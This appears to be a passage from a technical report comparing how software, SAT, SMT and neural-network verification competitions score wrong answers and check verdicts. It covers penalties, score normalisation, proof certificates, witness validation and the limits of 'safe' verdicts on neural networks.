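Winterer and colleagues defend the fixed penalty by arguing that any error "renders a solver untrustworthy for that division". They chose a penalty of 2 to balance the community's wish for reliable solvers against the risk of stifling innovation. By their calculation, a team whose solver can handle every formula in a division should enter it if the chance of a soundness bug is below 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%.

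SV-COMP's 94.1% is the confidence needed for one answer, while SMT-COMP's figure covers a whole division, so the two can't be compared directly. If a solver gives 1,000 answers and its errors are independent, a 33% chance of at least one error means each answer is about 99.96% likely to be right.

In practice, one bug tends to cause many wrong answers, so errors are not independent. This is a good argument for a fixed penalty. A solver with 500 wrong answers may have only one faulty line of code, and a scheme that deducts points for each wrong answer would penalize the solver 500 times for that line.

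The compromise is harsher in the difficult divisions. Under the 2026 formula, cvc5's winning result in the 2025 Equality division (1,714 of 4,426 formulas) would be worth 0.55 points without errors and −7.29 with one or more. A solver with that result would gain on average only if its chance of a bug were below about 7%, rather than 33%. A team with an experimental method for quantifiers may do better in the overall ranking by staying out of the division, even though solvers have the most room to improve on these formulas.

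### How normalisation changes the price

SV-COMP adds one more step, which has a large effect on both the ranking and the cost of an error. Its categories vary greatly in size, so the organisers normalise the scores before combining them. If a category has k subcategories, and a verifier scored s₁ to s_k in them on n₁ to n_k tasks, its combined score is

(s₁/n₁ + … + s_k/n_k) × (n₁ + … + n_k)/k

In other words, they work out the points per task in each subcategory, add these up, and multiply the sum by the average number of tasks per subcategory. The six main C categories in 2026 had 36,402 tasks, an average of 6,067 each. The calculation for the top two verifiers follows, with the contributions rounded.

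| Category | Tasks | UAutomizer: score | Contribution | CPAchecker: score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a forbidden function | 14,375 | 8,243 | 3,479 | 12,866 | 5,430 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | 3,957 | 5,792 | 4,646 | 6,800 |
| Concurrency | 3,124 | 2,986 | 5,799 | 2,146 | 4,168 |
| Overflows | 8,218 | 10,831 | 7,996 | 8,474 | 6,256 |
| Termination | 2,146 | 2,616 | 7,396 | 1,152 | 3,257 |
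| Software systems | 4,394 | 730 | 1,008 | 1,496 | 2,066 |

UAutomizer officially scored 31,472 points and CPAchecker 27,979, even though CPAchecker solved more tasks (21,632 to 16,550). CPAchecker both proved more properties and found more violations, so the double points for proofs do not explain UAutomizer's higher score. Without normalisation, CPAchecker would have scored 35,532 points and UAutomizer 28,028.

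Most of the difference comes from one subcategory, Hardness, whose 6,789 tasks make up 19% of the C collection. CPAchecker scored 8,628 points there and UAutomizer scored 664. But Hardness is one of 14 subcategories within one of six categories, so its weight in the overall score is 1/84, or 1.2%. Normalisation reduces CPAchecker's lead in Hardness from nearly 8,000 points to about 508. Meanwhile, UAutomizer gains more than 4,100 points on CPAchecker from termination, which has fewer tasks than any other main category.

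Normalisation is a reasonable way to reward breadth. Without it, whoever contributed the largest batch of tasks would have a great deal of influence over who wins. But it makes the overall score hard to interpret. A reader who wants to know which verifier solves more of the collection will get the wrong answer from the medal table.

Normalisation also means that a wrong proof has no fixed price. It costs 32 points in its own subcategory, but the organisers normalise first within each main category and then again across the six. In a subcategory with n tasks, in a main category with k subcategories, the cost in overall points is

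32 × 6,067/(k × n)

For a subcategory of average size, this comes to about 13.5 points for tasks on reaching a forbidden function and 90 for termination. For the first kind of task, the actual penalty for a wrong proof ranges from 10 points (in a subcategory with 1,400 tasks on floating-point numbers) to 283 (in one with 49 tasks on bit-level operations). The penalty would be even smaller in the Hardness subcategory, but a wrong proof is impossible there because every program satisfies its property. For termination, the penalty ranges from 30 points to 1,428.

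The figure of 1,428 is for a subcategory with 34 tasks. By comparison, proving all 6,789 properties in Hardness would earn a verifier 867 overall points. UAutomizer won by 3,493 points, so it would have lost the title with three wrong proofs among those 34 tasks.

The break-even confidence stays at 94.1% throughout, because normalisation multiplies the reward and the penalty by the same factor. Normalisation does change where a team should spend its time. A week spent removing a bug that affects a few termination tasks could add more to its score than a new technique that proves thousands of properties in Hardness. There is no reason to think an undetected endless loop is 140 times as dangerous as an undetected error in floating-point code. The ratio comes from how many tasks people happened to contribute and how the organisers grouped them.

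Normalisation can also limit the effect of a very bad result in one subcategory. Nacpa, a tool that selects and runs other verifiers, scored −40,158 in Hardness. At 16 points each, a score that low requires at least 2,510 false alarms. Nacpa still finished with 5,959 points for tasks on reaching a forbidden function, because the heavy losses were confined to one of 14 subcategories. If it had made the same proportion of errors in all 14, its score would have been far below zero.

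### Who made mistakes in 2026?

Medallists still make mistakes, though most make very few. Beyer and Strejček report every medallist's errors. These are the figures for the overall C and Java rankings and for concurrency, which had the most errors of the six main C categories.

| Ranking | Verifier | Score | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C overall | UAutomizer | 31,472 | 16,550 | 7 | 3 |
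| C overall | CPAchecker | 27,979 | 21,632 | 4 | 0 |
| C overall | Symbiotic | 25,471 | 16,158 | 2 | 3 |
| Concurrency | Deagle | 4,630 | 2,513 | 1 | 3 |
| Concurrency | Dartagnan | 3,516 | 2,052 | 3 | 1 |
| Concurrency | iekke | 3,428 | 2,473 | 44 | 22 |
| Java overall | JBMC | 1,561 | 1,033 | 1 | 13 |
| Java overall | GDart | 1,470 | 920 | 1 | 1 |
| Java overall | JLiSA | 1,311 | 617 | 0 | 0 |

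In the other five main C categories, the only wrong proofs by medallists were two by Symbiotic, which won memory safety all the same.

UAutomizer was wrong about once in every 1,700 definite answers and CPAchecker about once in every 5,600. Under the scoring scheme, a verifier could be wrong once in every 17 and still gain points overall. The leading teams are therefore much more careful than the scoring requires, perhaps because a wrong proof embarrasses a verifier's developers regardless of its effect on their ranking. The training phase also lets teams fix most of their errors before the evaluation, so their error rates on unfamiliar programs may well be higher.

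The newcomer iekke took bronze under this scheme even though it gave 66 wrong answers, about 2.4% of its definite answers. But it finished only 88 points behind Dartagnan, so with somewhat fewer errors it would have won silver.

SMT-COMP's ordering would have produced different winners from the same results. Of the three Java medallists, only JLiSA made no errors, and it would have finished ahead of GDart and JBMC, in that order. Among the three C medallists, CPAchecker would have been first with four errors, followed by Symbiotic with five and UAutomizer with ten. All three would have finished behind Goblint, which came fifth among the eligible tools in the actual ranking. Goblint proved 10,364 properties without a wrong proof and seems never to have reported a violation. The comparison is a little unfair, since the teams tuned their tools to SV-COMP's rules and would have been more cautious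 under SMT-COMP's. Still, separate awards for the most capable and the most trustworthy verifier could have gone to different tools.

A new SV-COMP ranking counts only "holds" verdicts, and Beyer and Strejček describe it as a comparison of how well verifiers prove programs correct. UAutomizer won it despite three wrong proofs, while Goblint and Mopsa, in second and third place, had none.

Some tools have very large negative scores. Infer, a static analyser that Facebook developed to point out likely bugs to its programmers, scored −131,447 on tasks that check whether a program can reach a forbidden function and −77,663 on overflow tasks. It had no team in 2026. In Hardness, where every program is correct, its score of −104,028 implies at least 6,502 false alarms on 6,789 programs.

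Infer's false alarms might be excused because it is meant to warn programmers, who can dismiss a false warning in a few minutes, but it also missed bugs. In the largest overflow subcategory it scored −75,263. False alarms on all 3,078 correct programs would account for only 49,248 of those points, so Infer must also have given at least 813 wrong proofs. The scores are good evidence that Infer's verdicts in SV-COMP are not proofs. They are much weaker evidence about its value to programmers, because SV-COMP did not measure how many of its warnings would have been worth reading.

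Teams that actively support their tools can also score below zero. CSeq scored −12,677 points on concurrency tasks, and SVF-SVC scored −9,866 on tasks about whether a program can reach a forbidden function.

Penalties matter most when tasks are so hard that verifiers earn few points. In 2026 Huawei sponsored a demonstration category of 66 difficult concurrency tasks, with prize money for the top three eligible verifiers. Goblint won 3,000 euros with 34 of 123 possible points, CPAchecker won 1,500 euros with 3 points, and UGemCutter won 500 euros with 1 point. ESBMC-kind, which gave answers more readily, finished with −70. Deagle, the winner of the full concurrency category, finished with −11. It lost 16 points, the penalty for one false alarm, on the tasks that check whether a program can reach a forbidden function. Without that penalty, it would have had about 7 points and beaten CPAchecker.

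## How are answers checked without trusting the tool that gave them?

Penalties for wrong answers work only if somebody notices the error. A recorded answer or a conflicting answer from another tool may reveal it, but many tasks have neither. A contest can also require each tool to supply a *certificate*, which is any data that lets another program check the verdict. The organisers then have to trust only the checker, which may be far simpler than the tool.

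Violations are usually easy to check, since the checker can run the program on the failing input. If a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, the checker can evaluate the formula with the solver's values. But "holds" and "unsatisfiable" are claims about every input or every combination of values, so the checker needs an argument, which can be very long. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) notes that certificates of unsatisfiability grow exponentially in the worst case, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. It adds that the largest certificates at recent SAT competitions are approaching a terabyte.

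### A proof in two steps

The SAT Competition has the most experience with such certificates. Its formulas are lists of clauses, and each clause offers several options, at least one of which must be true. Here is a formula with two variables and four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

No choice of a and b satisfies all four. A proof in DRAT, the competition's standard format for many years, needs two steps:

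- add the clause "a"
- add the empty clause

To check the first step, the checker sets a to false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true and clause 2 forces it to be false, which is a contradiction, so a must be true. In the second step, a is true, so clause 3 forces b to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false. This contradiction justifies the empty clause, which has no options and so can never be true. The formula therefore has no solution.

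The checker assumes the opposite of each new clause and follows the forced consequences until two of them contradict each other, so it never has to guess. Writing the proof is also fairly easy for the solver, because solvers deduce clauses like "a" during their search anyway. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), which uses such proofs for a problem in combinatorics, describes a DRAT certificate as the list of clauses the solver deduced, in order.

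A proof may also delete clauses. Once the checker has accepted "a", clauses 1 and 2 are redundant, and deleting them gives the checker less to search. DRAT also lets a proof add clauses that do not follow from the formula, provided they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable c and add "c or not a", since any solution of the old formula still works if c is true.

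*The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) lists four goals for the format: proofs should be easy for solvers to write, compact, and quick to check, and the format should cover every technique that leading solvers use. Resolution proofs, an older kind, are easy to check but do not meet the other three goals. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) describes them as often huge and says that important solver techniques are hard to express in them.

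### What did compulsory proofs change?

The SAT Competition gradually began to require proofs of "unsatisfiable" answers. It had separate tracks for certified answers in 2013, and according to its *Certified UNSAT* (2014), it accepted only DRAT proofs the following year. *Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination* (2023) explains that since 2016, solvers in the main track have received credit for an "unsatisfiable" answer only if a standard checker accepts their proof. Under the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a single wrong answer or wrong certificate disqualifies a solver from all awards.

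A wrong "unsatisfiable" can therefore earn credit only if the checker is wrong too. In a slide about two decades of the competition, Biere (2023) attributes "much more trusted results" to compulsory proofs. This is an expert's judgement, not a count of errors before and after the rule, but the proof checking makes it plausible.

The PB Competition, a related contest, tests pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, such as 2a + b + c ≥ 2. *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), its results page for one group of optimisation problems, warns that an "unsatisfiable" answer there "is not reliable". Without proofs, the organisers check only whether another solver has found a solution, which is roughly how VNN-COMP detects wrong proofs.

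Checking takes a lot of computing time and storage. In 2014, a few runs produced proofs of more than 100 gigabytes, the limit of the local storage, so the SAT Competition (2020) also accepted a more compact binary version of the DRAT proof format. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports limits of 5,000 seconds for the solver and 45,000 seconds for the checkers. A formula counts as unsolved if the checkers run out of time. Codel and colleagues say that checking takes roughly as long as solving, and ask whether a future track should rank solvers by combined solving and checking time.

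The rule also discouraged some good methods, such as parity reasoning, which handles constraints like "exactly one of x and y is true". Suppose a formula requires this of x and y, of y and z, and of x and z. Adding the three constraints gives a contradiction at once, because each variable appears twice, which makes the total even, but the constraints require it to be odd. Solver developers had little success turning this algebra into DRAT steps. *Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination* reports that, as a result, entrants in the main track had not used parity reasoning in recent years.

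The SAT Competition now lets solvers that cannot yet produce certificates enter an experimental track, but to win an award there they must outperform one of the top three solvers in the main track, according to its *Competition Tracks*. The parallel track requires solutions for satisfiable formulas but no proofs for unsatisfiable ones. Its 2026 winner was a version of Mallob, whose developers also entered a variant that checks its proofs as it runs. This variant performed significantly worse, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by their research group, SAtRes. The variant also used a different underlying solver, so checking may account for only part of the difference. At the 2026 SAT conference, the group presented PalRUP, a format that lets many processors write and check a proof in parallel.

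AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers also have separate awards, but they must follow the same rules as the other solvers in their track. So in the main track, nobody has to understand or trust an AI-generated solver's code before accepting its answers.

### SMT-COMP: solutions and cores

SMT-COMP has held an exhibition for proofs, but none of its five tracks in 2026 requires them. In two of those tracks, solvers must give other evidence for their answers.

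In the model-validation track, a solver has to provide values for everything the formula leaves open. A program called Dolmen then evaluates the formula with these values to check whether they satisfy it. For some theories, the values are hard to write down. If x is a real number and x × x = 2, for instance, no finite decimal equals x. Winterer and colleagues classed all divisions with non-linear arithmetic, arrays or datatypes as experimental in 2026 and proposed new notation for their solutions. Their rules are inconsistent about incomplete solutions, which count as erroneous in one place and are scored as "unknown" in another.

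In the unsat-core track, a solver must find a part of an unsatisfiable formula that is unsatisfiable on its own, called an *unsat core*. Suppose a formula requires x > 3, y < 10 and x < 2. The requirements on x contradict each other, so they form an unsat core. Smaller cores score higher, so the solver earns a point for leaving out y < 10.

The checker still has to establish that the smaller formula has no solution, because a core isn't a proof. The organisers give the core to a panel of solvers that made no errors in the same division of the main track, and accept it if more solvers answer "unsat" than "sat". A single "unsat" is enough if the others return "unknown". The published rules do not bar the solver that produced the core from being on the panel.

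A common proof format is harder to design for SMT than for SAT, where every proof step is a clause and one procedure can check nearly all of them. An SMT solver may show that x + y ≥ 5, x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2 cannot all hold by adding the last two to get x + y ≤ 4, which contradicts the first. For arrays, it may use the fact that writing to one position leaves the others unchanged, and for "for all" statements it has to record which values it substituted. Solvers also simplify formulas first, using many rewriting rules that differ between tools. A complete proof has to justify all these steps, and the checker has to support every rule. Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues call SMT proofs "a highly sought feature" and say that work to make SMT solvers as trusted as SAT solvers is ongoing.

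### What does a witness contain?

SV-COMP calls its certificates witnesses. Consider this program, in which execution must never reach `error()`:

```c
unsigned int n = read_number();
unsigned int x = 0;
while (n > 0) {
    x = x + 2;
    n = n - 1;
}
if (x == 7) error();
```

The loop may run more than four billion times, depending on the input. A correctness witness gives a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the start of the loop. Here the witness could give the loop's position in the file and the invariant `x % 2 == 0`, which means x is even.

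A validator can check that x stays even without running the loop. At the start x is 0, which is even. If x is even before a pass, it is still even afterwards, because the pass adds 2. When x exceeds the largest 32-bit value, it wraps round to 0, which is also even. Since 7 is odd, the program can never reach `error()`.

The invariant `x != 7` is also true, but much less helpful. It doesn't rule out x = 5, and adding 2 to that gives 7, so the validator cannot show that one pass through the loop preserves the invariant. It must first establish that x is always even, which repeats most of the verifier's work. The newest witness format, 2.1, lets a verifier declare that each pass preserves its invariants, but Beyer and Strejček say this feature came too late for the 2026 competition.

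If the programmer replaces `x + 2` with `x + 1`, an input of 7 makes the program reach `error()`. A violation witness could record that input and the path the program takes. Validators such as ConcurrentWitness2Test turn the witness into a test.

Endless loops are an exception to the rule that violations are easy to check. If a verifier reports that a program never terminates, a validator can't confirm this just by running the program, because it might still stop later. The validator needs an argument that the program can never leave the loop, which is a kind of proof. SV-COMP 2026 added 17 handcrafted tasks to test whether validators can handle witnesses of this type.

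### From witness to points

When a verifier returns a witness for a C program, a *linter* called WitnessLint first checks that the file follows the rules of the format. The organisers also check that the format is one they accept and that the witness matches the verdict. If a required witness fails any of these checks, the task counts as unsolved. There is no linter for Java witnesses, so the organisers skip that step.

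The organisers then run every suitable validator on the witness, and each may confirm it, refute it or reach no decision. A correct answer that requires a witness scores no points unless a validator confirms it. This rule matters most for tools whose witnesses are hard to check. On tasks about reaching a forbidden function, no validator confirmed 2,456 of ESBMC-kind's correct answers, or about a quarter of them.

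A witness needs only one confirmation, which may come from a closely related tool. CPAchecker, UAutomizer, Goblint and Mopsa compete as verifiers and also serve as validators, and Beyer and Strejček mention no rule against a tool confirming its own witnesses. This does limited harm in the contest, because the answer must also match the expected verdict. A user with a new program has no expected verdict, so a confirmation from the same code base is much weaker evidence.

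Validation takes a lot of computation. In the 2026 evaluation, it took 24 million runs and 8 years of processor time, nearly as much as the 9 years for verification. Validation in the training phase took another 18 years of processor time.

Until 2025, validators had up to 15 minutes of processor time to check a correctness witness, as much as verifiers had for the original task. The organisers cut this to 5 minutes in 2026 to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task is to solve. Validators get 1.5 minutes for a violation witness.

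Some checks still take about as much processor time as the proofs. On overflow tasks, UAutomizer used about 36 seconds per solved task when running as a verifier and about 31 seconds per decided correctness witness when running as a validator. The tasks differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough. Goblint needed less than a second per witness in the same category, but it decided about 35,000 witnesses, compared with about 44,000 for UAutomizer.

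### Which verdicts need no witness?

SV-COMP still accepts many "holds" verdicts without requiring a certificate that passes validation. "Demo" in the following table means that validators examine any witnesses, but the results do not affect the score.

| Tasks with C programs | Witness for "holds" | Witness for "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a forbidden function, most programs | Required | Required |
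| The same, with arrays, floating-point numbers or heap memory | No supported format | Required |
| The same, with concurrency | Demo | Required |
| Overflow, without concurrency | Required | Required |
| Overflow, with concurrency | Demo | Required |
| Memory safety and memory clean-up | No supported format | Required |
| Data races | No supported format | Required |
| Termination | Demo | Required |

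The gaps in witness checking are all for proofs, where a verifier answers "holds". A verifier can score for "holds" without a confirmed witness in the main categories for memory safety, concurrency and termination, which together have 9,415 tasks, about 26% of the C collection. Java has the same problem, because witnesses for "holds" are in demo mode for one of its two properties and unavailable for the other.

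The medallists' wrong proofs in the main C categories in 2026 were all in memory safety and concurrency. This does not establish that writing witnesses prevents wrong proofs, because concurrent programs are also harder to analyse, iekke alone gave most of the wrong proofs, and the medallists in termination gave none even though that category did not require witnesses.

Missing formats are one reason for the gaps. Another is that few validators can yet read format 2.1, which supports concurrent programs and termination. Beyer and Strejček list better formats and validators for these categories as research goals for the field.

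### Who checks the validators?

Validators are large programs with bugs of their own. Beyer and Strejček write that a 2022 case study found that validators could be much improved. Since 2023, SV-COMP has ranked validators for C programs in a separate track. In 2026, that track used 229,118 witnesses from the verifiers and 135 handcrafted ones.

The organisers know the right answer in advance for handcrafted witnesses. They also know it when the verifier's verdict was wrong, since any witness for a wrong verdict must be bad. A right verdict can still come with a bad witness, such as one with a false invariant, so the validators vote on the remaining witnesses. If at least two validators reach a decision and at least 75% of those agree, the majority's decision becomes the expected answer. Otherwise the witness is void. If developers challenge a result and convince the community that the vote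 was wrong, the organisers remove the witness.

These are the medallists for correctness witnesses across all C categories:

| Validator | Score | Witnesses decided | Wrong confirmations | Wrong refutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 89,983 | 74,061 | 11 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 71,251 | 73,398 | 2 | 16 |
| Goblint | 65,792 | 52,863 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong confirmation is the more dangerous error here because it supports a faulty argument. Eleven wrong confirmations in 74,061 is about one in 6,700, but the voting rule keeps such numbers low. The rule requires 75% agreement, so when two or three validators vote, all must agree, since two out of three is only 67%. Any disagreement among them makes the witness void, and nobody can be penalized for it. The SV-COMP results page lists 30,448 void correctness witnesses, or 22% of the total. Among violation witnesses in the newer formats, 40%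 are void.

Validators can also fail by reaching no decision. For Intel's TDX firmware, the results page lists 1,291 correctness witnesses that count toward scoring, all of them bad. CPAchecker scored 6 points on these, which is what six correct refutations would earn, and the other validators scored nothing. The validators seem to have confirmed none of the bad witnesses, but they also refuted almost none.

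### Can related tools agree on an error?

A vote among validators is good evidence if their errors are independent. Three of the nine validators for correctness witnesses come from the University of Freiburg, and one jury member from LMU Munich represents another three. The Freiburg tools share a framework called Ultimate, so a bug in it could affect all three.

Concurrent programs show how this might matter. UGemCutter and UAutomizer, both from Freiburg, scored 7,308 and 7,291 out of a possible 7,308 points for validating correctness witnesses for these programs. Goblint, the only other validator to score any points, earned 764, which corresponds to roughly 620 confirmations out of 4,749 good witnesses. For most of these witnesses, the two Freiburg tools probably cast the only votes, so they earned full or nearly full marks by agreeing with each other. Their results may well be right, but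 the scores are not evidence of that. The organisers kept this category in demo mode, so no medals depended on it.

Handcrafted witnesses are a better test because their expected answers do not depend on a vote. The maximum score for the 117 handcrafted violation witnesses was 176. Witch, from Masaryk University, scored 163, and Theta scored 24. CPAchecker scored −113, MetaVal −340 and UAutomizer −492.

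UAutomizer did well in other categories, winning both memory safety and overflows for violation witnesses in these formats. But its overall score was 972, and Theta took the bronze medal with 4,665. Without the handcrafted category, SV-COMP's normalisation would have given UAutomizer about 28,200 points, close behind CPAchecker. So a validator can agree with its peers on thousands of witnesses and still do badly on witnesses whose expected answers were set by a person.

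This supports the objection, though it does not show how often votes give the wrong result. People probably write handcrafted witnesses to probe difficult cases, so the error rate on ordinary ones should be lower. Whoever wrote these tests may also have misread the format. Related tools don't always give the same results either. LIV and CPAchecker have the same representative, but LIV finished with −65,595 points for correctness witnesses and CPAchecker with 71,251. Counting each family of tools as one voter would be an easy improvement, although it would void even more witnesses.

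### Checkers with proofs of their own

The SAT Competition guards better against faulty checkers by using ones that researchers have proved correct, which is feasible because the checkers are small.

A DRAT proof does not record which earlier clauses justify each step, so the checker has to search for them. This search needs heavily optimised code, which is hard to prove correct. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) splits the work between a fast, unverified program that adds hints to the proof and a certified checker that follows them. In the example with four clauses, the hint for "a" would be "use clauses 1 and 2", and the checker would only have to confirm that these lead to a contradiction.

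If a bug in the fast program produces a bad hint, the certified checker rejects the proof. The solver may then lose credit it deserved, but a formula with a solution cannot pass as unsatisfiable. Codel and colleagues report that checking proofs in LRAT, a format with hints, is much faster than solving. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021) proposes that solvers record more of the hints, which reduces the computation needed to add the rest.

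The SAT Competition's *Output Format* page lists several verified checkers, and each team chooses one. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, CakePB, as the formally verified back end of a program called VeriPB. The two programs check proofs made of inequalities whose variables are 0 or 1, and they are also used in pseudo-Boolean contests. In one of these contests, solvers had an hour per problem and checkers had five hours, according to slides hosted by CRIL, the University of Artois research centre that provided the computers.

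SV-COMP's validators are far from this. Most of them have to analyze C programs much as a verifier does, and C has no agreed formal semantics against which to prove a validator correct. Neural network verifiers raise further problems, including rounding errors.

Even a verified checker takes the formula as given. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations*, the program adds clauses during the search so that the solver can work through all the possibilities. It records them in the proof as "trusted additions", which the checker accepts without a derivation. The final "unsatisfiable" is therefore only as reliable as the code that added those clauses and the code that turned the original problem into a formula.

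## What does a "safe" verdict on a neural network establish?

In VNN-COMP, a "safe" verdict means that the tool found that no permitted input leads to a forbidden output. The verdict applies to one fixed network, one property and often a very small range of inputs. Tools do not supply a certificate with the verdict, so its reliability depends on the tool's method and arithmetic, and on whether other tools have searched for a counterexample.

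### Bounding two neurons by hand

The best tools in 2026, as in 2025, combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, which means splitting a problem into cases, according to Ladner and colleagues. A tiny network is enough to show how this works. It has one input x between −2 and 2, two neurons and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x + 1)
- y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The property is that y never exceeds 0.25.

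The simplest method tracks a range for each number. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 3, so the method can only show that y is at most 2 − 0 = 2, which doesn't prove the property. But h₁ is 2 only if x = 2, while h₂ is 0 only if x is −1 or less. No input does both, but the method misses this because it treats the two ranges as independent.

Linear bounds keep part of it by enclosing each neuron between straight lines in x. Over this range, h₁ is never above x/2 + 1, and h₂ is never below x/2 + 1/2. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the x terms and leaves y ≤ 1/2. The line s(x + 1) is a valid lower bound for h₂ for any slope s between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives y ≤ 2, a slope of 1 gives y ≤ 1, and 1/2 is the best choice. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes with the same kind of step-by-step optimisation used to train networks.

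No slope brings the bound below 1/2, so the verifier has to split the problem:

- If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. Since h₂ is never negative, y ≤ 0.
- If x ≥ 0, both neurons pass on their inputs unchanged, so y = x − (x + 1) = −1.

Both halves satisfy the property, and together they cover every permitted input, so the property holds. If the bounds for one half had still been too loose, the verifier would have split that half again.

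Splitting at x = 0 also separates the cases in which the first neuron is on and off. In larger networks, splitting inputs and splitting neurons are different strategies. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so halving every input range gives 32 boxes. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 input values, so halving every range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on large ReLU networks. Splitting neurons can also produce too many cases, since 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, but good bounds rule out most of these at once.

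On the 186 collision-avoidance tasks in 2026, the baseline tool SuperSimple, which doesn't split, proved 54 properties. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

### What do the properties cover?

A proof of local robustness covers a single input and its neighbours, so proofs about test images don't apply to new photographs. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed a benchmark of image classifiers trained to make such proofs easier. One of them labels 83.54% of its test images correctly. For 66.04% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that no change of up to 2/255 in each colour value can make the correct label wrong, and for another 6.58% it ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. Another network of the same design labels 57.19% of the images correctly, and 35.49% were proved robust to changes of up to 8/255.

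The neighbourhood can also be very small. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark covers slanted handwriting by placing a network that generates slanted digits in front of the classifier, so the proof covers only the images the generator can produce.

For controllers, the property may concern behaviour over time. In one benchmark by the α,β-CROWN team, the property is that a network keeps a small drone stable. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that must keep falling until the drone settles. To keep the task simple, the team replaced the equations of flight with a small network that approximates them, so a "holds" verdict doesn't account for the approximation error.

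Neural safety certificates make the most ambitious claims of the three. (The name is unfortunate here, because they are not certificates that accompany a verdict.) Such a network marks certain states of a system as safe, and the verifier must establish two things:

1. Every marked state satisfies the safety constraint, such as keeping a minimum distance from an obstacle.
2. From every marked state, the controller moves the system to another marked state.

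If both are true, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe for as long as it runs. This guarantee covers the whole permitted state space, while local robustness covers only the surroundings of a few data points. The 2026 benchmark had 12 such tasks, of which the best tools proved six and refuted six. The systems have two to six state variables, and the proofs assume that the systems' equations of motion are correct.

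One benchmark comes closer to language models. It uses medical queries and questions in which people ask whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. To represent different wordings of a sentence, the benchmark's proposers altered its characters and words, had another language model paraphrase it, and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier must prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label.

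Such a proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that supplies its input. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the box may contain points that match no sentence or match one with a different meaning. The proposers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems, which is a more modest goal than verifying those systems.

The new property format, VNN-LIB 2.0, should widen the choice of properties because it can express non-linear operations and properties that involve several networks. In 2026 every benchmark in the regular track had a 2.0 version, and four in the extended track existed only in that format.

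### How large are the networks?

| Networks in VNN-COMP 2026 | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 |
| Safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
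| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |

GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Some later open-weight language models have about a trillion.

Comparing parameter counts makes the gap look smaller than it is. The VGG-16 benchmark has 18 tasks, and in the easiest of them only one pixel may change, so most of the network's behaviour is not checked. The vision transformers are a better comparison because language models are transformers too. Their proposers considered unmodified transformers too difficult to verify, so they cut them down to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced one of the standard operations. The resulting networks are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16. The NeuralSAT team is working on larger transformers, judging by the title of a 2026 paper about GPT models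 that Ladner and colleagues cite.

### A verdict stands until somebody refutes it

Most tasks have no recorded answer, so when tools disagree, the rules require a tool that reports a violation to prove it with a counterexample. Its answer counts as correct if the organisers run the network on the counterexample and confirm the violation. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, every tool that answered "holds" gets its points.

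In the results tables, "holds" therefore means "nobody refuted it", which is weaker than "proved".

The 2026 benchmark on image generators shows the difference between a proof and a verdict based on sampling. Tools found valid counterexamples for 12 of its 21 tasks. SobolBox, which bases its "holds" verdicts on sampling, received credit for that answer on all nine remaining tasks, while α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each proved only eight. SobolBox may well have been right about the ninth, but it earned the same points for sampling as the other tools did for a proof. It also answered "holds" on two tasks with violations, and the penalties brought its score to −110, which the organisers raised to zero for that benchmark.

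Sampling often gives the right answer. On the collision-avoidance networks, SobolBox answered "holds" 115 times without an error. Other tools settled all 186 tasks, so there is good independent evidence for those verdicts. A reader cannot tell from SobolBox's score alone whether its verdicts have such evidence behind them.

### The same counterexample on two machines

The burden-of-proof rule requires everyone to agree on whether a counterexample works. In 2025 the organisers discovered that this could depend on the computer.

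Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Because this format cannot represent 16,777,217, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, while adding 2 at once gives 16,777,218. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on the two. An output very close to the limit in the property may therefore satisfy the property on one machine and violate it on the other.

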